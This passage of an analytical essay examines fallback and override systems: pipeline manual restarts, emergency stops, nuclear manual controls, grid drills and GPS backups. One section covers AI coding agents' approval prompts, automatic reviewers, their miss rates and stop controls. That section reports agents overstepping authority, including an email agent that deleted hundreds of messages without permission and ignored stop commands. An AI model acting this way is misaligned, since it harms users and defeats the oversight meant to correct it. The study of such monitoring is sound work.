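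Colonial was also in a weaker position with the criminals because it had little to fall back on. It paid them $4.4 million the next day. Blount said he wanted every available option for getting the pipeline back sooner. The company had good backups, but checking them took days, and the key the criminals supplied worked imperfectly. The FBI later recovered $2.3 million of the payment. Hydro could refuse to pay partly because most of its business was still producing.

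#### Who was supposed to plan for it?

In May 2022, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates US pipelines, alleged that Colonial had failed to plan adequately for a manual shutdown and restart. PHMSA had inspected the company's control room procedures in 2020, before the attack. It argued that Colonial's improvised approach to a manual restart could have damaged the pipeline and delayed its return to service, which made the fuel shortage worse. Of the nearly $1 million in penalties it proposed, $846,300 was for this allegation.

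These were allegations in an opening notice, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins disputed their basis. The firm's *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* pointed out that the shutdown had released no fuel and caused no environmental damage, and suggested that the agency might be stretching its safety powers to pursue political aims. The regulation behind the allegation requires operators to test, every year, an internal communication plan for operating the pipeline safely by hand. It does not specify how much of a pipeline a company must be able to run that way, or for how long. The firm has a point about the lack of a clear standard, but an operator that tested the plan seriously would have discovered how few people it could call on.

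The fine is also too small to justify much spending on preparation. If an attack like this came once in ten years and brought the same fine each time, avoiding it would justify spending about $85,000 a year, perhaps one technician's wages. Lost business gives the company a stronger reason to prepare, but most of the harm fell on people outside the company. Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. If each missing gallon cost the public 20 cents in higher prices, queues and detours, the shutdown would have cost them $20 million a day, while Colonial's net income in 2018 was less than $2 million a day.

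Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether the company had included how an attack would affect consumers or the economy when it weighed costs and benefits. "I would not say that we approached it that way," he answered, according to the U.S. Senate record. He added that safe operation had always been the company's main goal and that its board had never refused money for security. He may well have been right about the board, but a manager who doesn't count the public's losses is unlikely to ask for money to train crews for a rare shutdown.

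The government's main response was to make manual operation less necessary. Security orders from the Transportation Security Administration now require major pipeline operators to separate their office and pipeline networks, so that the pipeline can keep running if criminals get into the office computers. Separating the networks would probably have prevented the 2021 shutdown, but it helps less when the control system itself fails.

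### Why emergency stops survive

An emergency stop is much better value for money than a crew that can run a plant by hand. Suppose the button, its wiring and the relay behind it cost €500 and last 20 years, or €25 a year. If the button has one chance in 10,000 each year of preventing a €1 million injury, it is worth €100 a year. It would remain worth its cost until the machine became four times safer. Workers also need almost no training to use it.

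Machinery law keeps the button in place even when that calculation favors removing it. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop, and the Machinery Regulation, which replaces it from 20 January 2027, keeps the requirement. Manufacturers can leave the button off only in limited cases, such as on hand-held machines or where it would not reduce the risk. This exception is sensible for machines that are more dangerous when they stop. Like the rule on checking trading orders, the law applies to every competitor, so none gains an advantage by leaving the button off. The regulation also adds a requirement that a human supervisor be able to stop self-driving mobile machines from a distance.

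The international standard ISO 13850 specifies how an emergency stop should behave:

- It must be available at all times and take priority over every other function of the machine.
- One action by one person must be enough to trigger it.
- Once pressed, it must stay engaged until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.
- The button must be red, with a yellow background where there is one.

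The standard also says that an emergency stop supplements guards and other protection but cannot replace them, because someone may already be hurt by the time anyone reaches the button. The button does not always cut the power at once, because a fast, heavy machine may stop sooner if its motor brakes it first.

Workers may now carry a wireless control panel with its own red button. Unlike the older, fixed buttons, this one does nothing if the panel has lost its connection or belongs to another machine. ISO 13850 therefore requires designers to prevent people from confusing working buttons with inactive ones, for example by lighting only those that work.

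A shutdown system that depends on software is also vulnerable to attack. In 2017, intruders planted malware in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers discovered the intrusion after the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. These controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program and takes no skill to use. It did not stop the malware because somebody had left it in the position that allows changes.

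### Nuclear plants: a manual control for when software fails

US nuclear regulators went further and required a way for people to act when the safety computers fail. Older reactors had analogue safety equipment and switches. When manufacturers proposed digital systems, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that several channels running the same software could all fail at once, as an aircraft's spare computers can.

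In 1993 the commission adopted a policy that required applicants to look for such common failures, analyse the effects of these failures in each kind of accident, and provide a different means of protection where a failure could disable a safety function. The main control room also had to have displays and manual controls that were independent of the safety computers and different in design. Operators could use these to check the state of the reactor and start its critical safety functions, including stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and sealing the containment building.

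The controls act on whole systems, so an operator can start emergency cooling with a single switch instead of opening a dozen valves in the right order. This takes much less skill than flying an airliner by hand, although the operator still has to recognise the emergency from the independent displays. Nuclear operators also train regularly in full-scale simulators, so they rehearse using the controls that the policy protects.

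Plant owners complained that the rules for digital equipment made upgrades slow and their cost hard to predict. Many kept analogue equipment from the 1970s, even as spare parts became scarce. In August 2022, the NRC's staff proposed letting applicants use risk estimates when deciding how to deal with common software failures. An applicant that could show a failure would add very little risk might not need a second automatic system of a different design.

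The commissioners approved the change in May 2023. They kept the requirement for independent displays and manual controls, but an applicant may now propose a different approach if the plant's design provides a comparable level of safety. The policy is looser than it was in 1993, but the burden of proof is still on whoever wants to leave out the manual controls, as it is for European airlines that want only one pilot awake. That seems a reasonable compromise. A small reactor that cools itself without pumps may have little for an operator to do, but the same case would be hard to make for a large conventional reactor.

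### A law to study simpler controls

The 2015 blackout prompted US senators Angus King and Jim Risch to ask whether American grids should bring back some older technology. Their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill, required the Department of Energy to run a two-year pilot programme in its national laboratories with volunteer companies. The laboratories were to look for new kinds of weakness in control systems and test ways of isolating the most important equipment from attack, including analogue devices, physical controls and other technology that an intruder cannot reach through a network. The act authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and a report.

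An analogue device is harder to attack remotely because it has no software to change. A mechanical governor, for instance, slows a turbine that spins too fast, and an attacker with a stolen password can't alter it. But it also can't report its condition to a control room, and a technician has to visit to adjust it for new circumstances. The idea was to use such devices at the few points where a wrong command could do the most damage.

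The results so far are mostly guidance. In 2022, a task force of government, industry and laboratory experts published a list of categories of weakness in industrial control systems, and the organisation that maintains the main public catalogue of software flaws has adopted it. That year the Department of Energy published a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which encourages engineers to assume that an attacker will get into the network and to design the plant so that the worst consequences remain impossible. The approach includes planning how the plant will run in a reduced state, by hand if necessary.

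This is useful advice, and engineers can apply it cheaply to a plant that is still being designed. But the act gave the department no new power to regulate, so no utility had to install or keep manual controls. The act might have done more if it had at least required companies to report which critical equipment they could still run by hand, since neither the public nor the regulators have a good count.

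### Practising by hand

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the FBI and the departments responsible for energy and water, advised owners of industrial systems to practise and maintain the ability to run them manually, and to routinely test their standby systems, backups and fail-safe mechanisms. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published principles for connecting industrial equipment to networks. These include having a plan for cutting the connections in an emergency, which depends on the plant being able to keep running without them.

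The advice can work in small systems. In January 2024, hackers got into the controls of the water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a tank overflow. Workers disconnected the automatic controls and ran the system by hand, and customers did not lose their water. A town with a few pumps and tanks needs only a few people who know where the valves are. A drill there might mean running the system without the screens for one morning a quarter.

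A realistic drill is harder to arrange for a large network. DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the Department of Energy held one in November 2018 on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Utility crews had to restart a small isolated grid from a complete blackout while mock attackers interfered with its equipment. Nobody can run such a drill on the grid that supplies New York City. A pipeline company could still run one section by hand for a shift, or send crews to every station without warning and count how many arrive and know what to do. Such a count would have given Colonial information about its crews that it got only during the attack.

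Drills on live equipment add some risk, because an inexperienced crew may make a mistake that the automation would not, so it makes sense to begin with sections the company can safely stop. The risk hardly justifies putting off practice altogether, since the crew would then first try running the equipment by hand during an emergency. Money is probably the greater obstacle. The advice from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and no public figures show how many operators follow it.

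An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 tested another kind of fallback, local controllers that can run without instructions from the grid operator. Intruders hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. At the farms, they damaged the devices that link the sites to the operator, much as the attackers in Ukraine had done ten years earlier. The Polish computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reported that the local controllers kept the farms producing electricity after the operator lost contact with them. At the heating plant, security software stopped the intruders from wiping computers, and the heat stayed on.

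No crew had to take over the turbines that day. A machine that keeps running safely when its remote connection fails can be a better fallback than a person with a handwheel, and nobody has to be trained for it. But this helps only while the machine should keep running. If the grid had suddenly had too much power, the operator would have needed those wind farms to cut their output, and somebody would have had to drive to each one in the middle of winter.

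## Why do AI agents ask for human approval less often?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for working on software. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the model proposes an action, which might be opening a file, changing a line or running a command. An ordinary program carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished, which may take three actions or several hundred.

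An approval prompt shows the user a command the agent wants to run and waits for permission. This is sensible because the agent often works with the user's own files and passwords, and a command that deletes a database can look much like one that copies it. Users can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits which files and websites its commands can reach. This limits the damage even when nobody is watching. But many ordinary tasks, such as downloading a software library, need access to something outside the sandbox. At first, users decided whether to allow it, but several vendors now give most of these decisions to a second AI model.

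### What a prompt costs

An approval request takes a few seconds to answer, but if the user is away, the agent waits until they return. If an agent asks for permission every ten minutes during a seven-hour task, and the user starts it at 10 p.m. and goes to bed, it will stop at 10:10 and do nothing until morning.

Customers want agents that can work without frequent approval prompts, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Zhou also runs three or four agents at once. If four agents each asked for permission every five minutes, their user would get a prompt every 75 seconds on average and have little time for anything else.

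Vendors promote their agents' ability to run for long periods unattended. Vorwerck's promotional article for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertises that the company's coding agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. OpenAI's staff make the same case for their own product, writing that "a personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes". Customers also complain about approval prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) quotes a user of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, who was "really tired of approving every single request".

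Approval prompts interrupt users even if every vendor has them, so a vendor has a reason to remove them before its competitors do. A check on trading orders, by contrast, puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its competitors don't use one.

### From prompts to automatic review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement for the replacement, describes the old default as safe but inconvenient, because users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

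Many users had already found ways around the approval prompts. They could turn off all the checks with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", or write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and that about 62 percent of users had at some point either turned off the checks or told the program to stop asking about commands.

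The prompts were disappearing before Anthropic changed the default, which resembles the drift that Rasmussen described. Any automatic check was an improvement for users who had turned all the prompts off, but it might not be for those who still read each one.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional trial for team customers. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. A second AI model, the automatic reviewer, checks most other actions against the user's request before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent can then look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

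Anthropic gives examples from its own offices. In one, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, the agent queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The reviewer blocked both actions, which a tired user might easily have approved. But companies pick their best examples, so these are weak evidence of how often the reviewer is right.

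On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users had set a different default. Large business customers could at first choose whether to adopt it. The product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the built-in default for newer versions of Claude Code and doesn't limit this to particular plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, starting the following week. Automatic review went from an optional trial to the normal setting in seven months.

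There is less public evidence to support the October extension, because the published test results cover only Claude Code. Sending an email can't be undone the way a change to a file usually can, by restoring an earlier version. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Removing approval prompts appears to have a substantial commercial benefit. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users submit about 25 percent more code changes for review. That may overstate the effect of removing prompts, since keen and productive programmers probably adopt new modes sooner. More submissions also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

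### Codex, Cursor and Kiro

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in its working folder and run local commands there without asking. It asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond those limits. In April 2026, OpenAI added an option called Auto-review, which sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drop in approval requests with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without a request. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Users therefore saw 3 prompts instead of 720,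 which fits the company's estimate that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often.

The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of the dangerous actions in a set of artificial cases where the agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee security, and that Auto-review is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Corrigibility researchers worry most about such models, and protecting against them therefore requires other safeguards.

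OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits and only the reviewer of exceptions changes. But the swap takes some authority from the user. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve the action for one more attempt. The reviewer considers that approval but may refuse again if company policy does not let users overrule it. An employer may want this when an employee is about to make an expensive mistake.

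Cursor, another coding tool, has made automatic review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and about 7 percent of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. These figures indicate how much inconvenience the feature avoids, but they don't measure its safety because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

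Amazon has been more cautious with Kiro. Giri and Raina found that, over one week, Kiro requested permission for 15.8 percent of its actions and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests, or 158 prompts and fewer than five refusals per thousand actions. In the same week, 13.4 percent of sessions started with approvals turned off. Amazon launched its own automatic reviewer in November 2026 but left it off by default. The reviewer can allow an action, block it, or refer it to the user if the case is unclear. In internal use, about 30 percent of actions went to the reviewer, which referred roughly 2 percent of those to a person, or about six per thousand actions. The median review took less than a second.

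### What 1,053 testers missed

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and the August figures put the rate at 97 percent. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. Testing whether users notice dangerous prompts requires showing them examples.

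A research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

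The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Session length made no difference to auto mode. The testers' decline matches the older laboratory finding that people lose attention when they watch for something that rarely happens.

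Distracted testers were a poor backup for auto mode here. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they should have caught about 16. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone.

#### How far the result reaches

Anthropic gains from this result, which it published when announcing a change that makes its product more attractive. It also paid for the study and chose the comparison. Its main claim about habit is still credible, because Amazon's users approve prompts at the same rate. Tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also offer some support for the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made changes in response to the tests.

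The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Someone paid to finish a coding task in a borrowed environment may reasonably assume that nothing there can do much harm. A programmer whose own database could be damaged has a stronger reason to read the command, so 13.6 percent is probably too low for careful users. But real users are not always careful. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent admitted that they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

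The study mainly compares auto mode with people facing a badly designed stream of prompts. The dangerous command appeared in the middle of a run of ordinary requests, and some testers had already answered 50 or more of them. The drop from 17 to 5 percent suggests that some testers would have done better with fewer prompts, although those who reached 50 may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue cannot fully explain the results, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have cared, or may not have understood what the command would do, and fewer prompts would solve neither problem.

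Auto mode achieved its high catch rate without blocking much ordinary work. In the March tests, it blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It did less well on dangerous actions from real work than on the planted commands. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the reviewer missed about nine of them (17 percent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Employees had refused some of these 52 actions, so people working on their own projects sometimes notice danger.

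Anthropic called the 17 percent "the honest number" and accepted that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. It described the feature as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when an agent is working on production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. The advice depends on users recognising dangerous work in advance and reading prompts carefully after a long time of hardly seeing any.

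The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the modes for different work. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session is flagged. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.72 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63 for manual approval.

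The evidence is fairly strong that automatic review is safer than prompts that people approve by reflex, and stronger that it is safer than having no checks. The experiment did not test whether it is safer than a person who has a few well-chosen decisions to make.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code can also be set to present a plan before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, thirteen times the rate for individual actions, so they evidently read them. Plans are written in ordinary language, users see them while still thinking about the task, and a bad plan can waste an afternoon.

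Many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. The 39 percent suggests that people pay attention to larger decisions, but it doesn't show that they would catch 39 percent of harmful ones. Nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many users noticed, although the method Anthropic used for its prompts would work for plans too.

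Approving a plan slows the agent down much less than approving every action, because the user answers while still at the keyboard and the agent can then run all night. But the plan covers only what the agent expects to happen. Publishing the report on a public website would not have appeared in a plan, because the agent thought of it only when the upload failed. The actions that follow an approved plan therefore need a further check.

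The automatic reviewer could provide that check and leave the doubtful cases to a person. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic reported in March. It stops about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who sees only those 48 finds a danger in about one prompt in six instead of one in a thousand, and so has much more reason to read each one. Kiro's referral of unclear cases works somewhat like this, as does the EU rule that lets a trader's risk department release a blocked order. The person would still never see the two dangerous actions the reviewer allowed.

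Some customers have built similar arrangements. Before auto mode, Zhou had begun writing a tool to approve the routine 90 percent of actions and send the sensitive ones to a person. With auto mode, Zhou still checks comments the agent writes on a colleague's code before they are posted. These checks are rare enough to be tolerable and cover actions that are hard to undo, so they are the ones most worth keeping.

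### From approving to interrupting

A user who has stopped approving individual actions can still interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

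These users seem to have replaced an approval prompt with a stop control. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are actively watching the agent. That is plausible, but the rise could be partly because users who no longer get a prompt before each action, where they could correct the agent, can object only by interrupting it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to continue.

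Most interruptions were probably not about safety. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the listed reasons have no separate category for danger. An AI model sorted the reasons, and all the data came from one vendor whose customers mostly write software, which is relatively easy to test.

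The agent's own pauses were another check. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help when the model detects its own uncertainty, but they don't catch confident mistakes, which were also the difficult case in the off-switch game.

A stop control works only if somebody is watching and the damage develops slowly enough to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and nobody was watching the agent that Nuro left running overnight. An action that takes a second is also over before anyone can interrupt it. In a separate sample of actions by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated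 that 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones.

Anthropic concludes from the study that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment supports it. Anthropic proposes judging oversight by whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene". That standard is demanding if applied seriously, because the user of an overnight agent is asleep. The automatic reviewer has to prevent harm alone, and the user can only inspect the results in the morning.

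### Can the user stop the agent?

If people interrupt agents instead of approving their actions, every agent needs a working stop control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that can run on their own had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Two of the five agents that operate a web browser, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in before a task was finished.

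Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents or withdraw the whole deployment, but not stop a single agent. If a company has 50 agents answering customers and one starts sending wrong refunds, the company can stop it only by abandoning the other 49 conversations too. Staff may hesitate to do that, as Knight Capital's staff may have hesitated to stop its router. Trading firms in the EU, by contrast, must be able to stop one faulty program alone.

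According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers used only public information, did not test the agents, and recorded how things stood on 31 December 2025. The index may therefore be too pessimistic about a product whose maker forgot to document a stop button, and too optimistic about one whose documented stop button fails when somebody needs it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email and calendars, and had told it to confirm with her before acting. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. When she connected it to her much larger real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking, and she could not stop it from her phone. Ahmed (2026), in *The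 world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her description of running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

The agent lost Yue's instruction when it condensed a long record of its work to save space, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Repeated commands to stop had no effect, and she had to end the program on the Mac mini running it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost. These accounts all come from Yue's posts, in which she called it a "rookie mistake".

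Both overrides that failed depended on the agent's cooperation. Yue's approval prompt was a sentence in the agent's instructions, so it disappeared when the sentence did. Her messages from the phone went to the same agent that was deleting the emails. The Cybercab's Stop button has the same weakness. Claude Code keeps some of its controls outside the model. If a user forbids a tool, the surrounding program blocks it in every mode, including the one that skips the other checks. A stop control can work the same way, and a button on Yue's phone that ended the program directly would probably have saved most of her emails.

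## What makes a backup last when the market would drop it?

Competition explains why some brokers stopped checking orders, but governments have also dropped backups, even though they had no rivals to keep up with. They wanted to save money or no longer saw a use for the equipment or the skill. Some later paid to restore a backup.

### Loran, a backup without an owner

LORAN-C was a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. A receiver compared when pulses from two stations arrived to work out how much further away one station was than the other, which placed the receiver somewhere on a curve. A second pair of stations gave another curve, and the receiver was where the two crossed. GPS is much more accurate, but its satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are very weak at the ground, so a small jammer can drown them out.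 Loran's signals were far stronger and much harder to jam.

In 2006, the US Department of Transportation asked a team led by Bradford Parkinson, who had directed the early development of GPS, whether the country still needed Loran. The team unanimously recommended completing an upgraded version, eLoran, and keeping it for 20 years as the national backup for GPS (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009, *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran*). The government had already spent $159 million and upgraded 20 of the 24 transmitters. Finishing the work, including four new stations, would cost $143 million, slightly less than the $146 million needed to decommission the old network. The team therefore called eLoran free, but this was true only of the construction. Running the network cost $37 million a year, or $20 million with fewer staff, and it had a $289 million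 backlog of repairs.

The Department of Homeland Security announced on 8 February 2008 that eLoran would be the backup for GPS. A year later, the department's budget included no money for it. A spokesman called the existing network antiquated and said that only a small part of the population used it, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009). The department expected to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) objected that these figures left out the cost of demolition and site cleanup. Parkinson's team expected that cost to be $146 million, which would reduce the five-year saving to $44 million.

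The shutdown began on 8 February 2010, two years to the day after the announcement. Homeland Security had certified a month earlier that GPS did not need Loran as a backup, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. The Coast Guard, which ran Loran, is part of Homeland Security, so the department that would save money by closing the system also judged whether the country needed it.

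Loran had few users partly because the government had taken so long to decide its future. Parkinson and colleagues warned that further indecision would effectively close the network, since nobody would make or buy receivers for a signal that might disappear. FPRI called Loran "an orphan". Shipping, aviation, phone networks and the armed forces could all have benefited from eLoran, but no single agency had enough reason to fight for it.

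#### A law without money

GPS interference has continued since then. In January 2022, an unauthorised transmitter disrupted GPS around Denver for about 33 hours. Such incidents are hard to count because the Department of Transportation's process for identifying them doesn't produce accurate or complete information, according to GAO, the congressional auditor.

Congress responded to the risk with the National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018, which told the Department of Transportation to provide a backup for the GPS time signals that phone networks and stock exchanges use to synchronise their equipment. But the duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations". According to a post by RNT Foundation, a group that campaigns for such backups, no administration has asked for the money, and Congress has paid only for studies and trials (*DOT must establish a terrestrial backup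 for GPS*, 2026). A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June still described the system as "unimplemented".

The United States may have been right not to build a government backup for GPS. In *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, written for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Mason, Bonomo and colleagues estimated that realistic GPS disruptions would have "surprisingly low" costs once people adapted and used the alternatives they already had. They concluded that a government backup was not justified unless it also served some other purpose, but recommended maintaining the varied existing fallbacks, including navigation by eye and on paper charts. DHS's *Report on Positioning, Navigation* likewise leaves users to deal with temporary outages. A phone company can prepare for them by buying a better clock,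 but the owner of a small boat may not prepare at all.

The British government is spending £71 million on eLoran and £248 million on a National Timing Centre to back up satellite navigation. Its space strategy, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion in a day and £7.64 billion in a week. If the two projects together prevented half the losses, the combined £319 million would be worth spending as long as the chance of a one-day outage during their lifetime exceeded about 46 percent, or the chance of a week-long outage exceeded about 8 percent. Running costs would raise both thresholds, as would any further spending on eLoran, since the government describes the £71 million as money "to begin work" on it.

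Britain has one working eLoran station, at Anthorn in north-west England, according to ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)*. One station can distribute the time, but a ship normally needs signals from at least three to find its position. The government hoped to start a first service by the beginning of 2028 and a full one by 2030, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) warned suppliers that its procurement dates were not firm. The armed forces are separately developing mobile transmitters under a £6 million contract, described in QinetiQ's *Team Elaris wins £6 million contract to prove satellite navigation alternatives*.

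eLoran equipment has become harder to buy. In January 2026 the UK government set aside £200,000 for prototype timing receivers from Chronos Technology. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) identifies Chronos as the only supplier developing a suitable system. Western governments let much of their own market for the technology disappear. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) notes that Loran continued in China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia after much of the West had shut it down.

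### A smaller network of beacons

The FAA took a more cautious approach with its VOR beacons, ground radio stations that show pilots their direction from the beacon. FAA (2011) reported that the agency had 967, more than 80 percent of which were past their economic service life. They cost over $110 million a year to run, and replacing them all would have cost over $1 billion. The agency proposed to close many as aircraft moved to GPS.

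The FAA first decided that the remaining network should let an aircraft that lost GPS anywhere in the 48 contiguous states reach an airport within 100 nautical miles and land there. According to the FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), the network would cover aircraft flying at least 5,000 feet above the ground, and the agency would keep most beacons in the western mountains. The early proposals would have closed about 500 beacons. A pilots' association argued for a larger network, and according to AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*, the planned closures fell to 308 while the number of airports meeting the landing standard rose from 145 to 189.

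Closing 308 beacons would save roughly $35 million a year if each costs about the average to run. The government expected a similar first-year saving from closing Loran, but here pilots keep a working fallback. A rule also gives operators a reason to carry the equipment, and Loran had no comparable rule. Commercial operators must have a second means of navigation, which can't rely on GPS if the first does. It can be a VOR receiver or equipment that measures the distance to other ground beacons, which the FAA is adding near busy airports.

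The smaller network also has problems. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the FAA had closed 215 beacons by April 2026 and planned to end the closure programme in July for lack of money. It will therefore keep some beacons it had meant to close. But it has more than 700 to maintain, most VORs and similar beacons are over 30 years old, and it has no contract to buy replacement VORs. It is considering taking parts from one beacon to repair another. *VOR Gaps* (Niles, 2026) proposed giving pilots and controllers information about gaps in coverage, which would also make the network's decline visible.

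The FAA has also kept instrument landing systems at the airports that airlines use. These systems use transmitters on the ground to give pilots vertical guidance as they descend to a runway. A satellite service provides the same guidance, but disturbances in the upper atmosphere interrupted it in January 2026.

### The Navy's throttles and sextants

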